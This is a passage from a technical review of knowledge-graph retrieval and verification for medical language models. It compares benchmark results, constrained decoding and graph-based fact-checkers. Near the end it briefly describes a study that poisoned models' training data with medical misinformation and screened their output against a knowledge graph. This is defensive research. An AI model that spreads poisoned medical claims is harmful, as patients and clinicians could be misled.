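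For DR.KNOWS, Gao reports that T5, an older Google model, got the best automatic scores after the team trained it on prompts that included the paths. The scores measured how far the generated diagnoses overlapped with the reference diagnoses in wording and in UMLS concepts. The team used 1,005 annotated intensive care notes, in which 49 per cent of the concepts in the reference diagnoses do not appear in the part of the note that the model receives, so the system has to infer them. In a second collection of 4,815 notes from Wisconsin hospitals, the figure is under 1 per cent. A program extracted the reference diagnoses for that collection, and a system could score well on it mostly by choosing concepts already in the note.

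Gao's team also designed a human evaluation, adapting a questionnaire about the safety of diagnoses. The evaluators found that DR.KNOWS's rationales agreed strongly with correct clinical reasoning. This is useful evidence about how the explanations read to people with medical knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the paths determined the diagnoses.

All three teams compared graph retrieval with systems that had no retrieved text. Their results show that outside facts can help a model, but not whether a graph helps more than ordinary documents would, or whether a strong recent model would still benefit from them.

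### Exam questions and invented facts

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru addressed the second question. They tested four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered alone, then with triples from a simple neighbourhood expansion in PrimeKG, and then with the results of Cypher queries. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries for all four models and could correct a query up to twice if the query failed or returned no results. The researchers repeated the Cypher setup with a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms, whose contents no model could have learned.

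| Model | MedQA, alone | MedQA, with nearby triples | MedQA, with query results | Invented facts, alone | Invented facts, with query results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

Retrieving facts from PrimeKG changed MedQA accuracy by at most 3.4 points, and that largest change was a loss. Across two full runs, the largest change was 5.5 points. With 150 to 200 questions per test, the margins of error were between four and seven points, so the graph may have helped or harmed slightly. An early trial with only eight questions had suggested that the effect fell from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 12.5 as the models got stronger. This pattern disappeared in the larger sample, which is a good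 reason to distrust small tests of retrieval.

They conclude that the models had already learned what PrimeKG contains. For example, one query correctly retrieved the first-line antibiotics for diphtheria, which any strong model has probably learned. But the graph may also have lacked the facts needed to answer many of the questions. The 82 per cent success rate counts every query that returned something, useful or not. MedQA questions typically describe a patient at length and ask for the best next step or the most likely cause, and a list of drugs linked to a disease may not be enough to answer that.

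The test with invented facts also differs from MedQA in that its questions came from the graph, so the graph always held the answer. A third experiment reduces this difference by putting 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones into the same graph. When given query results, all four models answered every question of both kinds correctly. Without them, the models scored between 22.5 and 32.5 per cent on the invented facts and 100 per cent on the textbook facts, so the graph could not improve accuracy on the textbook facts.

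Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that they did not test facts that a model recalls some of the time, which would be more informative. Joy and Su's gene questions probably come closer to testing such facts. On those questions, the weaker model gained 25 points from the graph and the stronger one gained nine, which fits the idea that retrieval helps in proportion to what the model doesn't know.

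A database lookup with no language model also scored 100 per cent on both the textbook and the invented facts. A developer had written the query in advance, and the program matched the result to one of the answer options. If the fact is in the graph and the question has a predictable form, the language model adds nothing to accuracy. It is useful for interpreting questions with unpredictable forms and for putting the results into words. A pharmacy that only wants a warning when a doctor prescribes fluconazole to someone on warfarin can run the query without a language model.

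Text worked as well as the graph in another of their tests. The researchers wrote 40 invented facts into documents and asked 80 questions about them. The models scored 20 per cent on their own and 100 per cent when given the relevant passage. A system that first extracted the facts into a graph also scored 100 per cent. Its advantages were that it used the language model 40 times instead of 80, because it could answer repeat questions about the same thing from the graph, and that it recorded where each fact came from. The researchers gave the model the right passage directly, so this test doesn't show how well either method works when the program has to find the passage among thousands of others.

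Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that makes the graph database they tested. Their MedQA result is more credible because it goes against their commercial interest. Their advice to use graphs for private data serves that interest, and the evidence for it comes mainly from fictional drugs and diseases.

### Graph retrieval compared with text retrieval

Prabha and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of graphs with text in patient care. They wrote 250 questions that patients might ask after surgery and built three systems using the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same collection of instructions. One system found evidence through a graph, one found passages by vector search, and a hybrid used both. Three clinicians judged every answer without knowing which system had produced it. The table shows how many answers at least two clinicians accepted.

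| | Graph alone | Text alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 routine questions | 99 | 197 | 199 |
| 20 emergencies | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 questions outside the subject | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| All 250 | 140 (56.0%) | 237 (94.8%) | 242 (96.8%) |

The hybrid and the text system differed on five questions, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.19 after correction for multiple comparisons). Three of the five were off-topic, such as requests for the weather or stock tips, which the system should decline. Prabha and colleagues attribute good performance on those to rules that screen the question before retrieval, not to the graph. On medical questions, the hybrid's advantage was therefore two answers out of 220.

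Even that advantage cannot be credited to the graph, because the hybrid also ran a second round of text search and could fall back on the text system. If the hybrid declined to answer and the text system had a better answer, the program substituted the text system's answer word for word. This fallback determined 112 of the 250 outputs (44.8 per cent). It also helps explain why the hybrid correctly answered every question the text system got right. Measuring the graph's contribution would require running the hybrid without the fallback, which Prabha and colleagues did not do.

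The poor result for the graph alone should not be generalized to all medical graphs. The team used rules to build a small graph from the instructions, with eight node types and five relation types. They deliberately did not connect it to the UMLS or SNOMED CT, whose synonyms might have helped with phrases like "itchy scar". The system also retrieved about eight text passages per question, but it found them through the graph, so if entity linking led to the wrong nodes, the passages were wrong too. The system correctly answered nine of the ten questions about pain but none of the ten about diet after surgery.

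The hybrid was also slower, taking 10.7 seconds per question compared with 4.6 for text alone. It retrieved more of the relevant material (recall was 0.85 against 0.80) but also more irrelevant material. Both systems missed the same two serious emergencies: a hot, swollen and painful leg that could indicate a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. The study is also limited because fifty of the questions had been used to tune the systems, and the clinical team wrote all the questions instead of collecting them from patients. No system answered without retrieval, so the results do not show how much Gemini could have answered by itself.

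A graph may help more when an answer depends on connecting facts from several documents. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, tested this with GraphRAG-Bench, a set of questions sorted by difficulty. Some questions draw on old novels and others on the cancer treatment guidelines of the NCCN, a US network of cancer centres. They compared ordinary text retrieval with seven methods that first turn the documents into a graph or a similar structure, using GPT-4o mini to write the answers. The table gives the accuracy scores for the medical questions and includes only the stronger of the two versions of text retrieval they tested.

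| Type of task | Text retrieval | Best graph method | Graph methods ahead of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a single fact | 64.7 | 66.3 | 1 of 7 |
| Reasoning across several facts | 58.6 | 62.0 | 3 of 7 |
| Summarising | 65.8 | 67.9 | 1 of 7 |
| Open-ended writing | 60.6 | 68.1 | 6 of 7 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that graphs have a clear advantage in complex tasks. That seems too strong for the medical questions, where most graph methods did worse than text at reasoning across several facts. The best one led by only 3.4 points, and picking it from seven methods after seeing the results overstates the advantage of graphs. On the novels, the best method led by over ten points on the same type of task, possibly because related facts are more scattered in a novel than in a medical guideline.

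The choice of method matters more than whether it uses a graph. HippoRAG2, which scored highest on three of the four medical tasks, gave the model about 1,020 tokens per question, compared with 954 for text retrieval. One version of Microsoft's GraphRAG gave it almost 40,000. Microsoft's method scored 38.6 on questions about single facts, 26 points below text retrieval, and very little of what it retrieved was relevant to the question.

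Irrelevant material can make answers less accurate, as *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) found with ordinary text. The study tested five open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of biomedical questions. Retrieval usually changed scores on open-ended questions by only a point or two, but it often lowered the smaller models' scores on multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell from 75.7 per cent to between 68.6 and 72.3, depending on the document collection used. The weak results for PrimeKG on MedQA may therefore have less to do with graphs than with retrieval for exam questions in general.

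Nourbakhsh and colleagues then selected 100 research questions for which a language model judged that every retrieval method had found enough information. Llama 3.1 70B answered 41 per cent correctly without retrieval and 66 per cent with passages from a keyword search. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, its accuracy fell to 26 per cent, well below its score without retrieval. Qwen2.5 72B did not benefit even from the relevant passages, scoring 38 per cent without them and 35 per cent with them.

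These models date from 2024, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues note that stronger commercial models may use evidence better. Their experiment involved no knowledge graphs, but it suggests that any benefit from a graph may come from keeping the input short, and that a program which expands a neighbourhood without careful ranking could lower accuracy. Developers who report a gain from a graph should therefore compare it with text retrieval of similar length, because it is easy to outperform a long and badly chosen set of passages.

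### Private and recent data

General models have also done well against commercial products that use retrieval. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) compared three general models with two clinical tools. According to Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's summary, the general models did better on MedQA, on HealthBench, which tests agreement with clinicians, and on real questions from clinical work. The clinical tools did no better than a search engine's AI overview. The study did not test knowledge graphs, and it cannot show that retrieval caused the difference because the products may also differ in their underlying models and instructions.

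Mandarapu and Kunkunuru checked some of the scores for the general models. GPT-5.2 got 90.0 per cent on MedQA, compared with the published 94.2, which they attributed to changes in the model over four months. They also questioned the published HealthBench score of 88, because even the ideal answers supplied with the full test score only about 47. They concluded that the 88 must come from an easier subset, on which GPT-5.2 scored 90.9. A score on that subset does not show how far the models fall short on the harder criteria. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru could not run the clinical tools themselves, so their checks do not overturn the ranking.

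Advocates of graphs reply that public exams are the wrong test of whether graphs help, because PrimeKG is public and the models have probably trained on it or its sources. A model cannot have learned a hospital's own protocols, its patients' records or last month's drug approvals. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru make this argument and recommend that developers use and test retrieval on such data. Their results with invented facts support the argument, and Song and colleagues' gains on GMDB cases are consistent with it.

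Retrieval is less necessary for recent facts than it seems, because models can sometimes infer them. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru took 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of their models had finished training, and asked the models to choose which drug treats a given condition. The models answered about 84 per cent correctly without retrieval, because drug names follow an international system in which the ending often indicates the class. For example, a name ending in "-trelvir" suggests a drug for COVID-19. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name does not indicate its use. The models chose it correctly in only one of 12 attempts, while a lookup in the graph found it. The wrong options were other new drugs, so the models could also work by elimination, which they could not do if a doctor asked an open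 question.

The case for retrieval is strongest for patients' records. A model may well have learned that fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, but it cannot have learned that a particular patient takes warfarin. Stinard's test on hospital records, using Claude Opus 4.6 (a newer model than GPT-5.2), fits this. Most of the gain came from giving the model passages from the patient's notes. The graph added to that gain only when its links were labelled and retrieval was suited to each type of question.

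Mandarapu and Kunkunuru leave a test on a real private clinical graph to future work. To be conclusive, that test would have to compare a model working alone, a good text search over the same records, and a graph system without a text fallback. It should also use questions that clinicians have asked, because when researchers write questions from a graph's contents, the graph always contains the answers.

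## Holding the model's reasoning to paths in the graph

With ordinary retrieval, a model can ignore the triples it receives or invent links between them. Several methods tie the model's reasoning more closely to paths in the graph. Their developers mostly tested them on general-knowledge questions, such as "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?", whose answers are nodes in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph.

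### Exploring the graph or planning a route

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets the model explore the graph one link at a time. For the question about warfarin and fluconazole, the model picks out the two drugs, and a program finds their nodes and lists the relations attached to each. Fluconazole has "treats" and "inhibits", and the model chooses "inhibits" as more relevant. The program follows that relation to CYP2C9, and the model judges whether the path so far is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, a second round adds "metabolises" and warfarin, and a third adds "can cause" and bleeding.

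In a larger graph, the model keeps the *N* best paths in each round, for up to *D* rounds. Choosing relations and choosing nodes each take up to *N* calls to the model per round. One judgement per round and a final answer add at most *D* + 1 calls, so the maximum is 2*ND* + *D* + 1. Sun and colleagues set both *N* and *D* to three, which allows up to 22 calls per question.

If the search reaches its maximum depth without finding enough, the model answers from parametric knowledge. It can also fill a gap partway through the search. In one example, the graph doesn't record which party holds the majority in Australia's parliament, so the model finds the prime minister in the graph and supplies his party from memory. Sun and colleagues present this as a strength, and it does let the model answer some questions that the graph alone could not. But no triple supports that part of the reasoning,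 and a reader who sees a path next to the answer may assume that the path supports all of it.

The early gains were large. On WebQuestionsSP, a set of Freebase questions, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 62.2 to 76.2 per cent, and on the harder ComplexWebQuestions it rose by nearly 20 points. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Llama-4-Scout. Accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions rose only from 64.4 to 66.0 per cent, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it fell from 11.7 to 10.7. The two teams scored answers differently, and Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Still, the smaller gain is consistent with ordinary retrieval, which also tends to help stronger models less.

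In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), the model plans a route before the program retrieves anything. The plan contains only relations, such as "inhibits, metabolises, can cause". The program starts at fluconazole, follows only links that match the plan, and returns the path through CYP2C9 and warfarin to bleeding. In a fuller graph, it would also return paths through every other drug that CYP2C9 metabolises and that can cause something, and the model would have to pick out the relevant path.

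A model that hasn't been trained on a graph lacks information about which relations the graph contains. The researchers therefore trained theirs to write the sequences of relations along the shortest paths between questions and their correct answers, and to answer questions from the paths that the program retrieves. Relations change less often than nodes, so an old plan can still lead to new facts after the graph is updated. But nothing forces the model to write a plan that matches the graph or to base its answer on the retrieved paths.

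### Restricting the output token by token

Linhao Luo, who led that work, then helped develop a method that prevents the model from writing a path the graph doesn't contain. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, apply the restriction while the model is generating text:

1. A program finds the nodes that the question mentions and collects every path of up to *L* links that starts from them.
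2. It writes each path as text in a fixed format, splits the text into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, in which paths that begin with the same tokens share a branch until they diverge.
3. When the model begins a path, the program looks up which tokens can follow the ones already there.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and selects the next token.
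5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the path is complete, then lifts the restriction so that the model can write an answer.

If *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, and *c(t)* is 1 when the tree allows that token and 0 when it doesn't, the new probability is:

*p′(t) = p(t) c(t) / Σ p(u) c(u)*

The sum runs over every token *u* in the model's vocabulary. In the small warfarin graph, the tree from fluconazole looks like this, leaving out paths that stop partway:

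```
fluconazole
├─ treats ─ candidiasis
└─ inhibits ─ CYP2C9 ─ metabolises ─ warfarin
                                     ├─ prevents stroke in ─ atrial fibrillation
                                     └─ can cause ─ bleeding
```

The table works through the algorithm with invented probabilities, treating each name or relation as a single token.

| Last token | Model's probabilities | After zeroing and rescaling |
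|---|---|---|
| fluconazole | interacts with 0.45, inhibits 0.30, treats 0.20, others 0.05 | inhibits 0.60, treats 0.40 |
| inhibits | CYP3A4 0.50, CYP2C9 0.40, others 0.10 | CYP2C9 1.00 |
| CYP2C9 | metabolises 0.90, others 0.10 | metabolises 1.00 |
| metabolises | warfarin 0.70, others 0.30 | warfarin 1.00 |
| warfarin | can cause 0.60, prevents stroke in 0.15, others 0.25 | can cause 0.80, prevents stroke in 0.20 |
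| can cause | bleeding 0.90, others 0.10 | bleeding 1.00 |

Choosing the most likely token each time produces the path to bleeding. In the second row, the model gave CYP3A4, another liver enzyme, a higher probability than CYP2C9. Fluconazole does inhibit CYP3A4, but the small graph has no such triple, so the program blocks a true statement. It then raises the probability of CYP2C9 from the model's 0.40 to 1.00. The rescaled number reflects how few options the graph left, not the model's confidence.

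Developers usually keep several candidate paths and rank them, and the ranking rule can change the result. With rescaling, the path to bleeding scores 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.48, and the path to candidiasis scores 0.40. Luo and colleagues' formula sets forbidden tokens to zero but doesn't rescale the others, so the path to bleeding scores 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90, or about 0.04. If the model gives "candidiasis" a probability of 0.50 after "treats", that path scores 0.10 and comes first, largely because it is shorter. *GRAFT* (2026), which uses a prefix tree to find scientific papers, ranks candidates by their average log-probability per token. That rule would put the path to bleeding first again.

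In the full system, a small model trained for the task generates ten paths, each with a provisional answer, and a larger general model reads all ten and gives the final answer. Luo and colleagues limited paths to two links because accuracy on WebQuestionsSP fell when they allowed three or four. With that limit, the tree from fluconazole would stop at warfarin. A second tree, starting from warfarin, would supply the link to bleeding, and the general model would have to join the paths from the two trees.

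### Valid paths and wrong answers

The restriction guarantees that every path the model writes exists in the graph. Luo and colleagues call such a path "faithful" and report a rate of 100 per cent, which follows from the design. But a path can exist in the graph without having determined the model's answer.

They also tried the system without the restriction. On ComplexWebQuestions, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but only 48.1 per cent of those answers came with a path that exists in the graph. The model evidently didn't need a valid path to answer these questions correctly, so the restriction improved the displayed reasoning more than the answers. On WebQuestionsSP, removing the restriction lowered both measures. In their survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the restriction doesn't cover the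 provisional answers or the final one.

A valid path can be irrelevant to the question. Asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a true path about her government post and answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane. In the warfarin example, the model could write "fluconazole treats candidiasis" and conclude that the prescription is suitable. The frequency of such errors depends on how well the model chooses among valid paths. ChatGPT scored 59.3 per cent on WebQuestionsSP by itself, but only 28.3 per cent when given restricted paths from an untrained Llama-3.1-8B. With paths from the same small model after training, it scored over 92 per cent.

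The answer also may not follow from the path. In one test without the restriction, the model wrote that the American footballer JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly gave his home town as Mobile, Alabama. The restriction would have corrected the path, but it doesn't apply to the answer the model writes afterwards. The model could therefore produce the full path from fluconazole to bleeding and then advise that the patient needs no extra monitoring.

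A missing link can make the right path impossible to write. Freebase didn't record who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, and the system answered "Ken Barlow". If the small graph lacked "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9", the tree from fluconazole would contain only the path to candidiasis. Rescaling would give both of that path's remaining tokens a probability of 1.00, so the model would have to write it even though it is irrelevant. Developers could add a "no suitable path" option to the tree, but the model would still have to choose it at the right time.

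Liu and colleagues describe later variants that update the tree as the model writes, check entity types against an ontology, or calibrate sets of paths statistically. They note that none of these variants ensures that a path addresses the intended question. A false triple in the graph also passes through all of them, because the program compares the path only with the graph.

### Training on reasoning taken from the graph

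In MedReason, a medical project from 2025, developers train a model on written reasoning based on graph paths. The trained model can answer without consulting the graph.

*VeriLLMed* (2026), a tool for finding errors in medical models' reasoning, links the diseases and symptoms in a question, and the correct diagnosis, to nodes in the graph. It finds the shortest paths from the question's nodes to the diagnosis, and a language model removes those that are clinically irrelevant to the case. The tool then compares a model's reasoning with the remaining paths. Developers can instead use such paths to create training data by having a language model turn them into an explanation and pairing it with the question and answer.

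This procedure works backwards from a known answer, so the path may differ from the one a doctor would take to reach it. The shortest path can also leave out the mechanism. If a graph contains a direct interaction link between fluconazole and warfarin as well as the path through CYP2C9, the procedure selects the direct link, and the model learns from that example that the drugs interact but not why.

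Training can greatly improve the choice of paths. Luo and colleagues trained their small models on shortest paths, and accuracy on WebQuestionsSP reached 87.5 per cent with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. With a 70-billion-parameter model that lacked this training, accuracy was 41.1 per cent, even with examples in the prompt. But when a trained model ran without the restriction, only 48.1 per cent of its paths were valid, so a trained model can still write plausible links that the graph doesn't contain. The model also needs retraining to learn any later correction to the graph.

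### Tests on medical questions

Luo and colleagues tried restricted decoding on 100 exam-style multiple-choice questions from MedQA, building the trees from a UMLS-based graph of 9,958 nodes and 49,974 triples. Accuracy rose from 64 to 66 per cent for ChatGPT and from 75 to 79 per cent for GPT-4o mini. With a sample this small, either gain could be due to chance. The model that wrote the paths had been trained only on Freebase questions, so this is also a weak test of what the method could do in medicine. Luo and colleagues suggest that specialised medical graphs may require knowledge that the model lacked.

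*TTFT-Aware Graph Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a more specialised medical design. A program searches for short paths between the medical terms in a question, under strict limits on time and length, and records the source of each link. The language model must then cite a path for every claim. For the warfarin question, this search would be well suited to finding the link between the two drugs, but it wouldn't look for paths to bleeding unless the doctor had mentioned it. Requiring citations makes claims easier to trace, though a cited path may still not support the claim.

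Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReGraM*, restrict the part of the graph that the model can use instead of restricting its tokens. The model assigns a question to one of five subject areas, such as drugs or genes, and splits it into up to three sub-questions. For each one, a program gathers triples from PrimeKG and selects 15 with this score:

*score(t) = 0.7 × similarity(q, t) × w − 0.3 × overlap(t)*

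Here *q* is the sub-question, *t* is a triple, *w* is the weight for the triple's relation in that subject area, and the overlap is the triple's greatest similarity to any triple already selected. The weights could make a safety warning less likely to be selected. For questions about drugs, "treats" has a weight of 1.5, "interacts with" 0.8 and "causes" 0.7. "Fluconazole treats candidiasis" therefore scores more than twice as high as "warfarin causes bleeding" if both are equally similar to the sub-question and neither overlaps with a triple already selected.

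If the model has ten or more facts, it is instructed to answer only from them. If it has one to nine, it may propose further triples, using only nodes in the selected region and permitted relations, and a second trained model accepts or rejects each one. If it has none, it answers from its parametric knowledge and states this in the answer. Lee and colleagues call the region a hard boundary. The region does strictly limit which facts can be looked up, but the limits on what the model writes are soft, because they depend on prompts and on a second model that can make mistakes.

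Lee and colleagues compared ReGraM with KGARevion, an earlier system that checks the model's proposed triples against a graph. Both used Llama-3.1-8B and PrimeKG. Across seven sets of medical questions, ReGraM averaged 54.2 per cent accuracy on multiple-choice questions, compared with 46.2 per cent for KGARevion. On short answers, which GPT-4o graded, ReGraM averaged 36.0 per cent and KGARevion 31.5 per cent. ReGraM did worse on short answers in PubMedQA, a set based on research abstracts, scoring 44.7 per cent to KGARevion's 53.5 per cent. The researchers attribute this to PrimeKG's poor coverage of those questions.

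Removing parts of ReGraM gives a less favourable picture of how it works. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in per cent.

| | KGARevion | ReGraM | Without subject weights | Without sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDDx-Expert | 33.8 | 45.9 | 39.3 | 41.4 |
| MedQA | 51.7 | 54.4 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| MMLU, medical | 62.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| PubMedQA | 54.8 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The two features that Lee and colleagues consider most important improved accuracy only on MedDDx-Expert, a set of difficult diagnostic questions. On short answers, however, removing them lowered accuracy on all four sets, though some of the changes are hard to believe. Removing the subject weights cut MedQA accuracy from 51.0 to 2.9 per cent, and removing the sub-questions as well raised it to 12.2. A formatting or grading failure seems to me at least as likely an explanation as a collapse in medical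 reasoning.

ReGraM's final answer can also contradict its evidence. One question asked for the likely diagnosis in a patient with chronic bladder symptoms, reduced bladder capacity and frequent urination. The retrieved triples and the intermediate answers all supported interstitial cystitis, the correct option, but the system chose chronic cystitis. When the correct answer was "none of the above", its accuracy was 19.7 per cent, slightly below KGARevion's 22.0. Lee and colleagues think that restricting the region pushes the model towards the most plausible option within it.

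The ReGraM paper doesn't compare the system with the same model working alone or with text retrieval, and no clinician judged the answers. The absolute scores are also low. Even the weakest model in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's tests scored far higher on MedQA without a graph than ReGraM did, so its gains provide little evidence about whether a strong current model would benefit.

### Cost, access and reliance on the graph

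Luo and colleagues measured the efficiency of the three earlier methods on WebQuestionsSP. Lee and colleagues timed ReGraM on medical questions, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| Method | Average cost per question | Access to the model | If a needed link is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 11.6 calls, 7,069 input tokens, 16.1 seconds | Text input and output only | The model may fill the gap from parametric knowledge |
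| Reasoning on Graphs | 2 calls, 521 input tokens, 2.6 seconds | Training for the model that plans | The plan finds no path, or only other paths |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 2 calls, 231 input tokens, 3.6 seconds | Training and control of token probabilities for the path model | The model can't write the path and may write another |
| Training on graph reasoning | One ordinary answer, after the cost of training | Ability to train the model | The link is absent from the training examples, but the model may already know it |
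| ReGraM | 1.0 second for multiple choice, 3.9 for short answers | Text input and output, plus a trained checking model | The model proposes triples or uses parametric knowledge |

Restricted decoding may take longer on a large medical graph. Building a tree of two-link paths took about 0.28 seconds per question on Freebase, including entity linking, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with their length. PrimeKG has about 80 times as many triples as the medical graph in the MedQA test. Building trees for common drugs in advance would save time, but someone would have to rebuild them whenever the graph changes.

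If a hospital uses a commercial model through a service that returns only finished text, it can run Think-on-Graph but can't restrict which tokens the model generates. It could instead restrict a small open model, have it write the paths, and pass them to the commercial model, as Luo and colleagues did with ChatGPT. The commercial model would still write the final advice without that restriction.

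For predictable questions, a database query written in advance gives the same guarantee as restricted decoding. When no path matches, the query returns nothing instead of an irrelevant path.

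## Checking a model's statements against the graph

Restricted decoding controls the path that a model writes but not the advice that follows it. A verifier checks the finished text, so it can cover the advice too. It doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so a hospital can use it with a commercial model that returns only text.

### From an answer to scored claims

Suppose a model answers the doctor's question with "Yes. Fluconazole treats candidiasis. It can cause nausea and does not affect warfarin." A typical checker works through five steps:

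1. It splits the answer into claims, each written as a triple.
2. It links the terms in each claim to nodes in the graph.
3. It looks for a triple or path that supports or contradicts the claim.
4. It scores the claim.
5. It accepts the answer, sends it back to the model for revision, or flags it for a person.

In the small warfarin graph, the first claim matches a triple exactly. The graph contains nothing about nausea. The path through CYP2C9 contradicts the claim about warfarin, but the checker can detect this only if it can infer that "inhibits" followed by "metabolises" is incompatible with "does not affect".

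Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a checker of this kind called FAITH. GPT-4o extracts the claims, with the help of five examples that clinicians wrote. The prompts ask it repeatedly for claims it may have missed and then tell it to re-examine its list with suspicion. A program matches the terms to UMLS concepts and finds the shortest path between each pair. For a path of *m* links, the score is:

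*score = S / (e^(100c₁)/u₁ + e^(100c₂)/u₂ + … + 1/uₘ)*

*S* is the average similarity between the embeddings of the path's relations and the embedding of the claim's relation. Each *u* measures how closely a relation on the path is associated with the claim's relation across the graph. Each *c* is the PageRank of a node in the middle of the path, which measures how central that node is. Long paths and paths through very general nodes therefore score lower.

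In an example with invented values, a direct link with *S* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8 scores 0.72. For the claim "fluconazole interacts with warfarin", the path through CYP2C9 might have *S* = 0.4, *u₁* = 0.8, *u₂* = 0.6 and *c₁* = 0.001, which gives 0.13. A very general middle node with *c₁* = 0.01 would lower the score to 0.08.

Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score suggests a contradiction. The formula's denominator is positive, so a score is negative only if *S* is. This is a weak way to detect contradictions, because phrases with opposite meanings, such as "treats" and "does not treat", often have similar embeddings.

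FAITH then averages the scores of all the claims in an answer. If nine claims score 0.5 and a dangerous one scores −0.5, the average is still 0.4. A hospital that wants to stop dangerous advice would do better to act on the lowest score than on the average.

### When the graph has no matching triple

The claim about nausea is true, and the small graph lacks it only because nobody added it, so its absence doesn't refute it. The closed-world assumption treats any statement missing from a database as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

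Under the open-world assumption, a checker can refute a claim only if the graph contains something incompatible with it, such as a triple with a negative meaning (a contraindication, for example) or an ontology rule that makes the claim impossible. Medical graphs contain few of these, so an open-world checker marks many false claims as unknown. A closed-world checker catches more false claims, but it also wrongly flags every true claim missing from the graph.

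The closed-world assumption is reasonable where somebody keeps a complete list. If a hospital's formulary lists every drug its pharmacy stocks, a drug missing from the list isn't in stock. No comparable list exists of all of fluconazole's effects.

Developers have handled missing facts in different ways. When FAITH cannot match a term, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the average, so an answer can score well even if FAITH never checked its most dangerous claim. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines the graph with passages from the medical literature, so an article can support a claim that the graph lacks.

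### Agreement with clinicians, and the effect of a damaged graph

Zhou and colleagues asked 20 UK clinicians to grade answers that GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official source gave to 16 medical questions. Each clinician graded five answers, and at least two clinicians graded each answer, so the test covered at most 50 answers. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' grades, which means they account for about half of the variation in those grades. The correlation for BLEU-4, an older metric that counts words shared with a reference answer, was 0.081. FAITH's scores are useful for comparing models, but the score for any single answer may be far from the clinicians' grades.

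The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they considered less than fully factual. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6 per cent of cases, the clinicians' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. This ranking narrows the search only if an answer contains many more than five claims.

Another test used FAITH scores to decide when GPT-4o should decline to answer MedQA questions. Withholding the lowest-scoring answers raised accuracy on the rest more than withholding the answers the model was least certain about. Zhou and colleagues also report that the remaining answers were more factual, but they measured this with FAITH itself, and removing the lowest scores always raises the average.

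Zhou and colleagues tested how much the method depends on the graph by damaging their copy of the UMLS in three ways. They deleted a random 20 per cent of the links, deleted 20 per cent of the nodes along with their links, or added 20 per cent more links that were false. They report that deleting nodes and adding false links both made the results worse. They do not say the same of deleting links, perhaps because the UMLS is so densely connected that another short path often remains. Deleting a node, by contrast, makes every claim about it unverifiable, and a false link can create a direct path between unrelated things.

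These errors were random, but errors in real graphs tend to cluster around particular sources and neglected diseases. A graph with fewer errors overall could therefore still do more damage in one area of medicine. Replacing the UMLS with PrimeKG or another public graph also affected performance, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### Flagging whatever the graph lacks

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on text containing medical misinformation, then used a closed-world check to screen the models' output for harmful medical statements. GPT-4 extracted triples from each passage, a program compared them with a knowledge graph, and any triple without a match counted as potentially harmful.

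The screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 85.7 per cent. These figures imply a precision of about 80 per cent, and a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives a precision of 81.3 per cent, so roughly one flag in five was wrong. The screen runs almost in real time. The researchers' institution, NYU Langone, describes the test as a simulation.

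The result depended on the choice of graph. Alber and colleagues used BIOS, a graph extracted automatically from PubMed papers, and reduced it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. When they tried the UMLS instead, they could match only about 11 per cent of true, harmless statements to it, so a closed-world check would flag almost nine in ten. For example, they could not connect "appendicitis" to "appendectomy" in the UMLS.

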